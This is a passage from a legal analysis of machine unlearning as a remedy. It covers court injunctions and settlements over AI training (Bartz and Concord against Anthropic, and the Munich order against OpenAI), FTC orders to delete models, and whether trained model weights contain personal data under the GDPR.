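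In its 2023 complaint against Microsoft and OpenAI, the *New York Times* asked the court to order the destruction of "all GPT or other LLM models and training sets that incorporate Times Works." Before granting this, a judge would have to find infringement and decide when a model "incorporates" an article.

### Specific terms and contempt

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail, without referring to another document, what it forbids or requires. "The developer shall unlearn the novel" would probably be too vague, since engineers use "unlearn" for anything from retraining a model to making it refuse requests. "The model shall pass MUSE" refers to another document and doesn't specify which of the six criteria count or what score is sufficient. A workable order would identify the versions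 of the model and the edition of the book, and would specify how to choose the test prompts, how many attempts to allow, which sampling settings to use, and the worst result the court will accept.

If the novelist thinks the developer has disobeyed, she can ask the judge to hold it in civil contempt, which is meant to force compliance or compensate her. She generally needs clear and convincing evidence that the developer violated a specific order. In *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a bankruptcy case that drew on the general rules of civil contempt, the Supreme Court held that contempt is inappropriate if there is a "fair ground of doubt" about whether the order barred the conduct. Any vagueness in the order about what counts as removal therefore helps the developer.

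Good intentions don't excuse violating an order, but the Ninth Circuit treated substantial compliance as a defense in *In re Dual-Deck Video Cassette Recorder Antitrust Litigation* (1993). A few technical violations do not defeat that defense if the party has made every reasonable effort to comply. A developer accused of violating a ban on outputs would have a good defense if it had tested its model thoroughly and missed one rare prompt, but not if it had known of a prompt that produced a banned output and done nothing about it.

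*TiVo v. EchoStar* (2011), a patent dispute over video recorders, shows how much can depend on an order's wording. A court had ordered EchoStar to stop infringing TiVo's patent and to disable the recording functions of most of the infringing machines already in customers' homes. EchoStar instead sent out new software that it said no longer used the patented method. The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, sent the question of whether EchoStar had violated the ban on infringement back to the trial judge, who had to consider whether the modified recorders were more than "colorably different" from the old ones and, if not, whether they still infringed. But it upheld the finding of contempt for disobeying the order to disable the recording functions, because EchoStar had left them on and it was too late to object that the order was too broad.

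By the same reasoning, a developer under an order not to reproduce the novel could defend itself with evidence that the unlearned model no longer reproduces it. If the order instead required the developer to shut down or delete a named model, that evidence would not help. The developer would have to ask the court to change the order first.

### Fines in Germany

A German court enforces a prohibition under section 890 of the Code of Civil Procedure. If the defendant violates the prohibition, the winning side can apply for a fine of up to €250,000 per violation, which goes to the state. If the fine can't be collected, the court can order detention of up to six months. The court must have threatened these penalties in advance, usually in the judgment itself. The winning side can normally enforce a first-instance judgment during an appeal by posting security.

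The party that won the order has to prove the violation, and German courts also require fault, although negligence is enough. An imperfect technical fix can therefore breach an order without leading to a fine. Suppose a court forbids a chatbot from reproducing a song, the developer unlearns the lyrics, and the chatbot later prints two verses. That output violates the order, but the developer can be fined only if it failed to do everything possible and reasonable to prevent it. The developer would have to explain its precautions, and an independent test before release would help its case. Once the first leak comes to light, a second would be much harder to excuse because the developer would know that the fix is unreliable.

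The Munich order against OpenAI also forbids storing the lyrics in models in Germany. OpenAI may not satisfy that part of the order just by ensuring that the model no longer outputs them. If GEMA recovered a verse from the unlearned weights after many attempts, the enforcing court would have to decide whether the model still stored the lyrics in the sense the judgment prohibits. German courts extend a prohibition to conduct that is the same in its essential features, so OpenAI could still be in breach even if the recovered verse were slightly altered.

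Under section 98 of the German Copyright Act, a rights holder can separately demand the destruction of unlawful copies. The section excludes disproportionate measures and does not apply to severable parts of a copy that are lawful. The lawmakers had physical objects in mind, but a developer could cite both limits to argue for unlearning instead of destroying the model. Whether a novel is "severable" from a network that uses the same weights for all its English is a technical question. Experiments by Ghosal and colleagues suggest that the novel often isn't severable.

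### The books Anthropic agreed to destroy

The largest American settlement over AI training, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, orders destruction, but not of the company's models. Three authors sued Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for downloading books from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training models on the authors' books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. He assumed, as the authors contended, that the trained models retained compressed copies of their books, but he still considered the training fair, in a case where the authors had not complained of any infringing output. On that view, a court may be unable to order a model destroyed under section 503(b) even if the model is a copy, because the section covers only copies made or used unlawfully.

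The parties settled two months later for $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 for each of about 482,000 books. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) requires Anthropic to destroy the original files it downloaded from the two libraries and "any copies that originate from the torrented copies." Anthropic may keep scans it made from printed books, even of titles that were also among the pirated files. It must finish the deletion within 30 days of the final judgment, unless a legal duty to preserve evidence prevents it, and then certify the deletion in writing to the authors' lawyers. The clause does not require an oath or an outside audit.

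The clause is headed "Dataset Destruction Obligations" and does not mention models. Elsewhere in the agreement, Anthropic states that no part of the two pirate collections was in the training data of any of its commercially released language models. If that is true, there is nothing from those files to unlearn in the released models. The statement does not cover models that Anthropic trained but never released. If Cooper and Grimmelmann are right that a model can be a copy of a book it has memorized, one could argue that an unreleased model trained on the pirated files is a copy that originates from them. But the parties more likely meant only stored books, given the heading and the references to "files" and "scanned copies."

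On July 20, 2026, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement over one class member's objection that it should require the deletion of AI models. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) overruled the objection because the request went beyond the settlement and the remedies available under it. The order is not a ruling that copyright law forbids such a remedy, since a judge who reviews a settlement decides whether it is fair and doesn't write a new one.

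Counting 30 days from the judgment gives a deadline of August 19, 2026. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026), filed on September 2, confirms that no class member appealed in time and that the settlement had taken effect. It covers payments and does not mention the certificate, which Anthropic must send to the lawyers rather than file in court. The court kept the power to enforce the agreement, so the authors could return to the judge if they thought Anthropic had kept pirated files.

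The authors also kept some of their claims. They can still sue over anything a model outputs and over Anthropic's conduct from August 25, 2025, onward, according to the National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). An author who finds that Claude reproduces her book could therefore bring a new case and ask for removal.

Kawrani and Joshi, two law students at Nirma University in India, criticize the settlement for covering stored datasets but not what models have learned from them. They argue that an order to delete data will either force a company to rebuild its model or be merely symbolic. This is a good criticism when unlawful data went into a model. It applies less well to *Bartz*, where the judge had ruled that the unlawful act was building the pirate library, which Anthropic has agreed to destroy.

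### Guardrails for song lyrics

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, a group of music publishers accused Anthropic of training Claude on their lyrics and letting it reproduce them. They asked for a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case is going on. The parties resolved part of that request by agreement on December 30, 2024. Anthropic promised to keep its existing guardrails against reproducing the publishers' lyrics and to apply them to future models (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains “already implemented Guardrails”*, 2024). It may change the guardrails as long as it does not materially weaken them. If the publishers think the guardrails are failing, they can complain to Anthropic, and the court can settle disputes (TheLawyerMag, *AI company Anthropic agrees to chatbot ‘guardrails’ in lyrics lawsuit*). Judge Eumi Lee approved the agreement,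 making it a stipulated preliminary injunction (Mealey's, *Music Publishers, Anthropic Agree To Lyric Output Injunction*, 2025).

This order requires output suppression, so Anthropic can comply without changing the weights, and it sets no fixed limit on leaks. To show that Anthropic had weakened the guardrails, the publishers would need to know how well the guardrails worked at the start. Suppose 1,000 test prompts produced lyrics twice in January 2025, and 1,000 similar prompts produced them ten times from a later model. If the guardrails were equally good both times, there would be only about a 2% chance that at least ten of the twelve leaks came from the later test. That would be fairly good evidence of a decline, but only if someone had run the first test and the two sets of prompts were comparable.

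The publishers also wanted to bar Anthropic from training future models on unauthorized copies of their lyrics, a request that Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Agrees to Enforce Copyright Guardrails on New AI Tools* (2024) described as still pending after the agreement. Lee denied it in March 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) summarizes her decision as finding the injunction overbroad and unnecessary to prevent irreparable harm. Her reasoning would also make it difficult to get an early order to unlearn, because a plaintiff would have to define precisely which works the order covered and explain why money could not make up for leaving them in the model until the end of the case.

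Both sides have since asked Lee for summary judgment, a decision without a trial (PayAuthors, *Anthropic tells Judge Lee the Ninth Circuit's Doe v. GitHub ruling supports*, 2026). At a hearing in late October 2026, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). In early November, a federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive over more than 20,000 songs but allowed the publishers to amend them (Law360, *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

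Neither *Bartz* nor *Concord* has so far required anyone to change a model's weights. The Munich order against storing lyrics comes closer, but it leaves the method to OpenAI. Farella Braun + Martel's *Machine Unlearning*, an undated note from an American law firm, reports that no legal opinion has yet used unlearning as a remedy. The firm thinks courts could order it as a form of restitution, the principle that a wrongdoer should restore things to their original state. Just as a trespasser has to leave the land, a developer might have to remove the data from its model.

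### Models the FTC has ordered companies to delete

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has gone further than the copyright courts. In 2019 it ordered Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested data from Facebook users, to delete the data and any work product that originated from it, including "any algorithms or equations." The company was already bankrupt, so the order had little practical effect.

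The next case set the pattern. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever. The FTC accused it of misleading users about facial recognition and of keeping photos after people had closed their accounts. Everalbum had also taken millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with faces from public datasets, and used the result to develop facial recognition technology. The 2021 settlement introduced the term "Affected Work Product," defined as

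> any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information

that the company had collected from users of the app. Everalbum had 90 days to delete or destroy all of it. It also had to give the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, to confirm that it had done so.

A year later, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo settled government allegations that they had collected children's personal information through a weight-loss app without properly notifying parents or getting their consent. The companies paid $1.5 million and had to destroy models and algorithms, defined almost as in the Everalbum order but with children's personal information in place of biometric information. Because this was a court order, violating it could lead to contempt. Everalbum's was an administrative order, which carries civil penalties that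 can exceed $50,000 per violation, and each day of continued disobedience counts as a separate violation.

The FTC used similar terms in several later cases. In 2023 it required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete images from its facial recognition system, along with models and algorithms derived from them, and to tell third parties to do the same. Its 2024 deletion order against the antivirus company Avast covered products and algorithms that a subsidiary had derived from people's browsing records. In January 2025 the FTC finalized an order against the location data broker Gravy Analytics that covered data products developed from past location data.

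### Would an unlearned model comply?

The Everalbum definition depends on how a company developed a model, not on what the model now contains. Suppose Everalbum had run an excellent approximate unlearning method on its facial recognition model, and no test could distinguish the result from a retrained reference model. The company would still have developed the model "in part" using its users' faces, because the new weights were derived from weights trained on those faces. On the definition's plain wording, it would have to delete the model even with a perfect benchmark score, or a proof that the model satisfied the definition of approximate unlearning with a tiny ε.

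A model trained from scratch on other data would comply. A set of separately trained SISA models probably would too. The company would delete the models trained on users' faces and train replacements, but it could keep the others, since it had not used those faces to develop them. In either case, the best evidence would be records of the data used in each training run. Even after a full retrain, the FTC could argue that the company had developed the new algorithm partly with users' faces if it had used them to choose the network's design or training settings and then reused those choices.

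Other orders have been more flexible. In January 2024 the FTC settled with X-Mode Social, a seller of location data, and its successor Outlogic. The settlement required them to delete past location data and any products made from it, unless they obtained consumers' consent or ensured that the data was de-identified or no longer sensitive. This exception depends partly on the data's present state, not only on its history. The FTC could write a similar exception for models from which a company had demonstrably removed someone's data, and would then need a test for removal. A company under an older order could also ask the FTC to reopen and modify it on the ground that unlearning methods had improved.

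The FTC has become less inclined to restrict AI companies since it wrote these orders. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan called for reviewing the commission's existing orders and changing any that unduly burden AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews. That order had not required Rytr to delete a model, so setting it aside did not repudiate algorithmic disgorgement. But it suggests that the FTC would be more receptive than in 2021 to a company asking for a narrower remedy than deletion.

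In Europe, a regulator might also order the erasure of the entire training dataset or of "the AI model itself," according to a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board that Kawrani and Joshi quote. The opinion is guidance, not an order against any company.

### The case for a narrower remedy

The main argument for unlearning as a remedy in *Forget Me Not?* (Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, 2026) is proportionality. Deleting a large model because a tiny fraction of its training data was unlawful also destroys what it learned from everyone else's data. The cost to the company then depends on how much it spent on the model rather than how much harm it did. The paper draws on the law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend, who would have courts consider how culpable the company was, how much the unlawful data contributed to the model, and whether a milder remedy would work. It also cites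 research in which splitting a model into parts let engineers remove one part of the data in about 0.3% of the time a full retrain would take, with a slight loss of accuracy.

Under the proposal, a company's promise to unlearn would not be enough. An order would name the permitted methods and require tests before and after unlearning, as well as records from which an auditor could reproduce the retraining. A company that could not meet these obligations by a deadline would have to delete all or part of the model. Filters and refusal training would be acceptable for controlling outputs, but would not satisfy a duty to delete.

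The threat of deletion gives companies a good reason to build models that support unlearning, but also a strong reason to claim that the unlearning worked, since a company that admits failure loses its model. The proposal therefore depends on independent verification, and Hutson and colleagues acknowledge that current techniques cannot always prove that unlearning worked. For now, a regulator can check deletion more easily than approximate unlearning, though it cannot be certain of deletion unless the company's list of copies is complete.

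A company may have made further versions of the model, built it into other products, or trained a smaller model on its outputs (distillation). Hutson and colleagues want orders to cover all these descendants and to require an inventory of them. The company may also have to withdraw the old version to protect the people whose data it removed. A 2021 study by Min Chen and colleagues, which Hutson and colleagues cite, showed that an attacker who can compare a model before and after unlearning can sometimes work out whose data the developer removed, and sometimes more accurately than with the original model alone.

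### The benefit that remains

Disgorgement ordinarily means giving up the gains from a wrong. An unlearned model may keep some of them, like the improved mathematics in the example from Yoon and colleagues. Even perfect unlearning would not take back the customers, investment and experience a company gained while the unlawful model was on the market. Critics can therefore accept every technical claim made for unlearning and still object to it as a remedy. Deleting the model would not take back those gains either, but the company would lose much more than it would through unlearning.

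Suppose a developer can license some data for $1 million or take it without permission, with a 10% chance of getting caught. Training its model cost $100 million. If the only penalty is unlearning at 0.3% of that cost, or $300,000, taking the data has an expected cost of $30,000, and a developer that cares only about money will take it. If the penalty is deletion and the developer has to retrain the model, the expected cost is $10 million, and it will buy the license. A $10 million fine on top of the unlearning would also make the license the cheaper option, since taking the data would then have an expected cost of $1.03 million. That is just enough to deter the developer, and it doesn't require destroying a model that cost $100 million to train.

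A copyright court can combine remedies in this way because it can both award damages and order a developer to remove a work, but the FTC often can't. It generally has no power to fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, and in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) the Supreme Court removed its main way of recovering money in court. Everalbum paid nothing, so it would have lost very little if the FTC had let it unlearn its users' faces and keep the models. WW and Kurbo had to pay because the children's privacy law provides for civil penalties, so the case for accepting unlearning is stronger under that law.

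## When does a trained model contain personal data under the GDPR?

Everalbum had to delete its models because of how it had built them. Under the GDPR, more depends on what a model contains now. Article 17 lets people have *personal data* about them erased, so the private person whose address the developer scraped can demand a change to the weights only if they contain personal data about her. Even if they don't, the developer still has to deal with its dataset and any outputs that reveal her address.

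### Identifiable by whom?

Article 4(1) defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person." A page that gives someone's name and home address clearly qualifies. In harder cases, Recital 26 requires considering all the means that the controller or anyone else is "reasonably likely" to use to identify the person, given the cost, the time and the available technology. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about IP addresses, the EU's Court of Justice held that a means doesn't meet this test if the law prohibits it, or if it would take so much time, money and labor that the risk of identification is insignificant. Data for which the risk is that low counts as anonymous, and the GDPR doesn't apply to it.

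In September 2025, the CJEU decided *EDPS v SRB* (*Case C-413/23 P*), which concerned data that one organization could link to individuals and another apparently could not. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular. It passed comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, without telling the people who wrote them. According to the legal journal eucrim, the Court held that the comments were personal data because they expressed their writers' opinions, and that they could remain personal data for the SRB even if Deloitte could not tell who wrote them. But coded data is not necessarily personal "in all cases and for every person," a phrase quoted in A&O Shearman's *CJEU clarifies concept of personal data for a transfer of pseudonymised data*. If the codes effectively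 prevent a recipient from identifying anyone, the data is anonymous for that recipient. The Court sent the case back to the EU's General Court.

By the Court's reasoning in this case, which did not involve AI, a set of weights could be personal data for one company and anonymous for another. A developer that still has the training data can check whether an address in an output is real, while a company that only licenses the model may not be able to. The Court also held that data can become personal for the sender if the sender passes it to someone who can identify people from it. A developer that publishes its weights therefore has to consider whether anyone who downloads them could identify people.

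### Two conditions for an anonymous model

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a model trained on personal data is always anonymous. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) concluded that it is not always anonymous and that authorities have to decide case by case. The opinion does not bind courts, but national authorities must take "utmost account" of it, and the EDPB notes in slides (2025) that a binding decision in a particular dispute could follow.

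Some models are never anonymous because their purpose is to supply personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Other models may still have "absorbed" personal data into their parameters. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if two things are insignificant for every person in the training data:

1. the likelihood that someone extracts personal data about that person directly from the model, and
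2. the likelihood that someone obtains such data, intentionally or not, by querying it.

A filter can help with the second condition but not the first, because the EDPB wants authorities to consider direct access to the model as well. How thoroughly they should test depends on who can get that access. A model that only employees can use may need less testing than one anybody can download. Authorities should also consider how rare and precise the training records are, what other information an attacker could find and at what cost, and how the technology is developing.

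A general-purpose chatbot will probably fail these conditions, because anyone can ask it where a well-known politician was born and get the correct answer, which is personal data from the training set. Developers of large language models can therefore seldom realistically claim that the whole model is anonymous, and the practical dispute will be over whether the model contains data about a particular person. A model that contains many facts about politicians may still not contain a private person's address.

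### From the EDPB's list to measurements

The EDPB lists attacks that a developer might test against and evidence that an authority might ask for. This list is the closest thing to an official protocol for evaluating removal, but it includes no metrics or pass marks, and the EDPB calls it neither exhaustive nor prescriptive. The table pairs each technical item with a measurement that could serve as evidence.

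| EDPB item | Possible measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct extraction | Probability of the person's data given likely preceding text, calculated from the weights, before and after quantization | Covers only the people and prompts tested |
| Personal data in answers to queries | leak@k on both ordinary and hostile prompts | Can miss rare leaks |
| Regurgitation | Verbatim overlap, extraction strength | An address may be too short to rule out a guess |
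| Membership inference | Share of training records that the test identifies at a fixed, low rate of false alarms | Does not show that anyone can recover the content |
| Attribute inference (guessing a fact about someone) | Accuracy compared with a model trained without that person's data | Needs a reference model |
| Model inversion and reconstruction (working back from the model to its training data) | Closeness of the rebuilt records to the real ones, compared with the same reference | Needs a reference model and the original records |
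| Exfiltration | Attempts to get data or weights out of the system | The EDPB does not define the term |
| Privacy-preserving training | ε and δ from differential privacy | Protects a record, which may not be everything about a person |
| Ratio of training data to parameters | Tokens per parameter | Says little about any one person |

The last item resembles Suno's argument about its model's capacity and has the same weakness, because one address takes up almost none of a model's capacity.

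The EDPB also expects documentation. Ideally, the developer can produce any data protection impact assessment, its data protection officer's advice, the sources of its training data with their web addresses, and the measures it took for each source. It should also describe the attackers it considered and report who tested the model, when, how, how thoroughly, and with what results. If an authority can't confirm from these documents that the developer took effective measures, it may conclude that the developer has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted anything from the model.

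The EDPB stresses that passing every test shows only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried. Dorna and colleagues' quantization results illustrate this.

The requirement that the risk be insignificant for *any* person is very demanding. Suppose an examiner picks 1,000 people at random from the 10 million in the training data and can't extract anything about any of them. The usual rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the model leaks data about fewer than 0.3% of the 10 million, which could still be almost 30,000 people. The examiner would do better to look for the people most at risk, such as those whose details appear on many pages.

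The EDPB singles out differential privacy among training methods. The guarantee covers everyone in the training data without sampling, but someone has to check what counts as one record. If each page is one record, an ε of 0.1 keeps the effect of a single page small. But if the same address is on 50 pages, the effects can add up, and even with a negligible δ, an outcome can become up to e^(50 × 0.1), or about 148, times more likely. That may still be harmless if a model trained without those pages would produce the address once in a billion attempts. With an ε of 2 per page, the limit for 50 pages is e^100, which is too high to offer any protection.

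If a developer broke the law while training a model but later makes the model anonymous and can demonstrate this, the EDPB considers that the earlier violation should not affect the lawfulness of using the model. The Everalbum order gave that company no such option. But unlearning one person's address does not by itself make a model anonymous, because the model has to meet both conditions for everyone in the training data.

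### The draft guidelines on anonymization

In July 2026 the EDPB published a more general test for anonymous data, the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). They are a draft. The public consultation closed on October 30, 2026, and the EDPB may still change the text. The draft updates a 2014 opinion by the EDPB's predecessor and sets out three criteria:

- **No record isolation.** The data contains no combination of attributes that is unique to one individual.
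- **No linkage.** Nobody can match a record with information about the same individual from another source.
- **No inference.** Nobody can use the data to draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual.

Data that meets all three criteria is anonymous. If it fails one, it may still be anonymous, but someone has to investigate further. For example, if a model was trained on data from a rowing club's members, a successful membership inference test may reveal that Alex belongs to the club. Membership in a web-scale training set usually reveals much less, because it shows only that a page about the person was online.

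The first two criteria mainly concern tables with one record per person, and a model's weights contain no such records. The EDPB therefore discusses AI models mostly under the third criterion, inference. Someone might prompt a model with what they already know about a person and learn something new. This violates the inference criterion only if the new information relates to a particular person, could affect her rights or interests, and relies on the model rather than on general knowledge or facts about the population at large. For example, one may guess from "green is a popular colour" that Connor likes green, but this doesn't make the statement personal data about Connor.

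The EDPB would ideally check whether an inference relies on someone's data by tracing how the inference was made. This is rarely possible with a neural network, so the draft uses a comparison instead. Let *D* be the original data, *D*′ the same data without anything about the person, and *A* the process (training, in the case of a model) that turns data into the version being examined. An inference about the person comes from their data if it works only from *A*(*D*), but not if it works equally well from *A*(*D*′).

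*A*(*D*′) is almost the same as the retrained reference model that researchers use to judge unlearning, but the two can differ in what data they leave out. A researcher removes the forget set, which may be a single page with the address, while the EDPB's comparison removes all data relating to the person. A second page with her address would stay in the training data for the researcher's reference model but not for the EDPB's. For evidence under the GDPR, the forget set should include everything about her that the developer can find.

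Developers will not retrain a frontier model for each person who asks. When neither tracing nor comparison is possible, such as when the original data no longer exists, the draft lets the developer show instead that general knowledge or facts about the population would have led to the same inference. For the address, the developer might test a model trained before the page went online. The EDPB does not set a tolerance for any of these comparisons, so it is unclear how much more likely the address is allowed to be under the developer's model than under the reference.

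The result of an identification method must also be reliable enough for someone to act on, though the method doesn't need to be certain and success against a single person is enough. In one of the EDPB's examples, someone guesses the salaries of all employees of a large organization and gets one right, but this doesn't count because they can't tell which one. An examiner should therefore record both whether the address appears and whether an attacker could tell it from incorrect addresses.

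### The contextual and simplified approaches

A developer can apply the three criteria in two ways. Under the simplified approach, it ignores differences in what people can access and asks whether anyone who had the weights and any useful extra information could learn something about the person with the address. If not, it can safely treat the model as anonymous with respect to her. If so, it can move on to the contextual approach, which follows the full legal test and asks who could realistically do this. The EDPB emphasizes that the simplified approach is not a separate legal standard, so she can't prove that the weights are personal data merely by showing that they fail it.

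If the developer keeps its model on its own servers, the relevant people might include its employees, its users, hackers and the police. The developer may generally assume that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. A ban in the terms of service counts for less, because the EDPB does not treat a contract as a legal prohibition. The EDPB also warns against assuming that nobody would be motivated to try. It expects AI agents to make attacks cheaper, and anonymous data can become personal again as techniques improve, so it recommends repeating the assessment periodically.

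Under the draft, the GDPR also applies to a whole dataset if even one person in it is identifiable and nobody handles the anonymous parts separately. Nobody can run half of a neural network's weights separately from the rest, so by this reasoning one memorized address would bring the whole model under the GDPR. The developer would not necessarily have to erase the whole model, because the right to erasure covers only data about the person who makes the request.

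### Hamburg's view that models store no personal data

The Hamburg data protection authority takes the opposite position in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a discussion paper published in July 2024, five months before the EDPB's opinion. The authority holds that language models store no personal data, so rights such as erasure apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs but never to the model itself. It also concludes that a company may lawfully use a model even if the developer broke data protection law in training it. A footnote cites similar guidance from the Danish authority, which compares a model to a statistical report.

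The Hamburg authority's main argument is that tokens, the fragments into which a model breaks text, don't refer to a particular person, and neither do the statistical relationships between them. A model breaks the name "Mia Müller" into tokens such as "M," "ia," "Mü" and "ller." It learns how they relate, for instance that "ller" follows "Mü" more often than "he" does, which would complete "Mühe," the German word for "effort." In earlier cases, the Court of Justice had treated IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because each of them refers to a particular person. If tokens and their relationships do not, the weights would contain no information "relating to" a person, and it would not matter how well anyone could extract data from them.

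By this argument, an address book stored on a computer would contain no personal data either, because the computer stores it as numbers that stand for letters, and no single letter relates to anyone. The information is in the arrangement of the letters. If a model's weights make one street and house number by far the most likely continuation of a woman's name, they encode an arrangement that is specific to her. The EDPB likewise considers that information can relate to a person even if its technical form hides the connection. The Hamburg authority correctly adds that models differ from encrypted files because no key restores the whole training set, but the woman's question is only about her own address.

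Other German authorities have also taken a different view. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the state's authority thinks a person may be identifiable from the numbers in which an AI system encodes data. The federal commissioner, the BfDI (2025), states that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. The law firm VISCHER's *Language models with and without personal data* treats the prompt as the means of identifying a person, and proposes assessing for each application whether anyone is reasonably likely to use such a prompt. This test fits *EDPS v SRB* better than a single rule for every model and user.

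The Hamburg authority has a better argument about effort. It argues that models usually reproduce training data only under targeted attacks, which require expertise and may be illegal if they break through technical protections. Later evidence weakens this as a general rule. GEMA got lyrics out of ChatGPT by asking for them, and two commercial systems continued a Harry Potter novel without anyone bypassing their safeguards. Someone who downloads published weights doesn't have to break through technical protections either. But the lyrics and the novel were famous texts that probably appeared in the training data many times. A page that appeared once is much less likely to be in the weights, so the Hamburg authority could be right about many private people even though its general rule is wrong.

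It also argues that an attacker can't tell a memorized fact from an invented one without the training data, which developers seldom publish. This is a serious obstacle for an attacker with a single answer, but asking repeatedly can overcome it. Suppose the address is ten tokens long and the model gets each token right with a probability of 0.8. It would then produce the whole address with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. In 100 answers, an attacker would see the right address about 11 times, and it would stand out if the wrong addresses were all different. At 0.3 per token, the right address would appear about six times in a million answers, and the attacker would be unlikely to notice it. In either case, a developer that has kept the training data can check an address against it.

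### The Digital Omnibus

The definition of personal data may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. Under its new wording for Article 4(1), information would not be personal data for an organization that cannot itself identify the person, and would not become personal data for that organization merely because a later recipient could identify them. A company that published weights might then argue that an address which only skilled outsiders can extract is personal data for those outsiders but not for the company. That argument would conflict with the EDPB's reading of *EDPS v SRB*, under which making data available to such outsiders can make it personal for the sender too.

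The EDPB and the EDPS, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, objected to the change in February 2026. They argued that a definition should state what personal data is, not what it isn't, and that the Commission should not decide through later implementing acts when coded data stops being personal (IAPP, *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*). Member states had also opposed the change. The Council, which represents their governments, agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the existing definition (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

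The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an earlier draft of the Council's position from June, would have the EDPB issue an opinion on anonymization techniques after a public consultation. One of its recitals states that an AI model may in some instances retain personal data. Recitals guide interpretation and do not create rights by themselves, but if this one became law, the Hamburg authority's position would be very hard to maintain.

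The European Parliament had not agreed on its position by late October, and negotiations among the institutions can't begin until it does. *Who in the EU Parliament fights for your privacy* (2026), by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyzes more than 1,000 of the amendments that members have proposed on the GDPR and online privacy. National leaders had called for agreement by the end of 2026. Until the institutions agree, the current definition of personal data and the Court's interpretation of it continue to apply.

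## What must a developer do when someone asks for erasure?

Suppose the private person finds that a chatbot gives out her home address and asks its developer to erase it under Article 17 of the GDPR. The address may be in the training dataset and the weights, and the chatbot may also find it by searching the web while it answers. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, recommends that the developer tell her whether it is treating her request as about the dataset or the model. Otherwise she might take "we have deleted your data" to mean that the chatbot can no longer give out her address.

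### Grounds and exceptions

Someone who wants data erased needs one of the six grounds in Article 17(1). Three of them will rarely help: withdrawal of consent, collection of children's data by online services, and deletion required by another law. Developers who scrape the web seldom ask for consent and usually rely on "legitimate interest," a legal basis that requires them to weigh their own interest against the interests of the people concerned.

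She can object to this on grounds relating to her particular situation, for instance that a violent former partner is looking for her. The developer must then erase the data unless it can demonstrate overriding legitimate grounds for keeping it, and it may struggle to explain why a general-purpose chatbot needs one private address. She can also argue that the developer no longer needs the data, or that it processed the data unlawfully. In its draft guidelines on web scraping, the EDPB tells developers to skip sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a CAPTCHA or a robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may collect. If her address came from such a site, the developer would find it harder to show that its interest outweighed hers.

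A person with a valid ground for erasure may still be refused under Article 17(3) of the GDPR, which lets a controller keep data that it needs for freedom of expression and information, legal duties and public tasks, public health, research and archiving, or legal claims. A minister who wants a scandal removed from a chatbot would probably fail because of freedom of expression. A developer whose dataset is the subject of a lawsuit could keep a locked copy as evidence, but the exception would not entitle it to train another model on that copy.

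### Finding one person's data

A developer doesn't usually need to know who the people in its dataset are, and Article 11 doesn't require it to collect or keep extra information just to identify them later. For example, CNIL says that a company that blurs the faces in a set of photographs need not keep the originals in case someone asks for erasure. If the developer can show that it can't identify a person, the right to erasure doesn't apply unless that person supplies information that makes identification possible.

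In this case she can send the web address of the page. CNIL suggests that developers index the addresses of the pages they scrape, though it doesn't consider this mandatory. With such an index, the developer can find the page and delete it from the dataset. The developer can also search for her street and name to find other copies.

The model is harder to search. CNIL recommends that developers of generative AI have a procedure for querying a model with chosen prompts, and accepts that they may ask the person for prompts she thinks reveal her data. If the developer still has the training data, it can find her data there first and then test whether the model reproduces what the page says. If the tests find nothing but can't rule out memorization, CNIL wants the developer to tell her both things. The developer should also run these tests with web search turned off. If the address comes from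 a search result, changing the weights won't help her, and she may have to approach whoever runs the search tool or the page itself.

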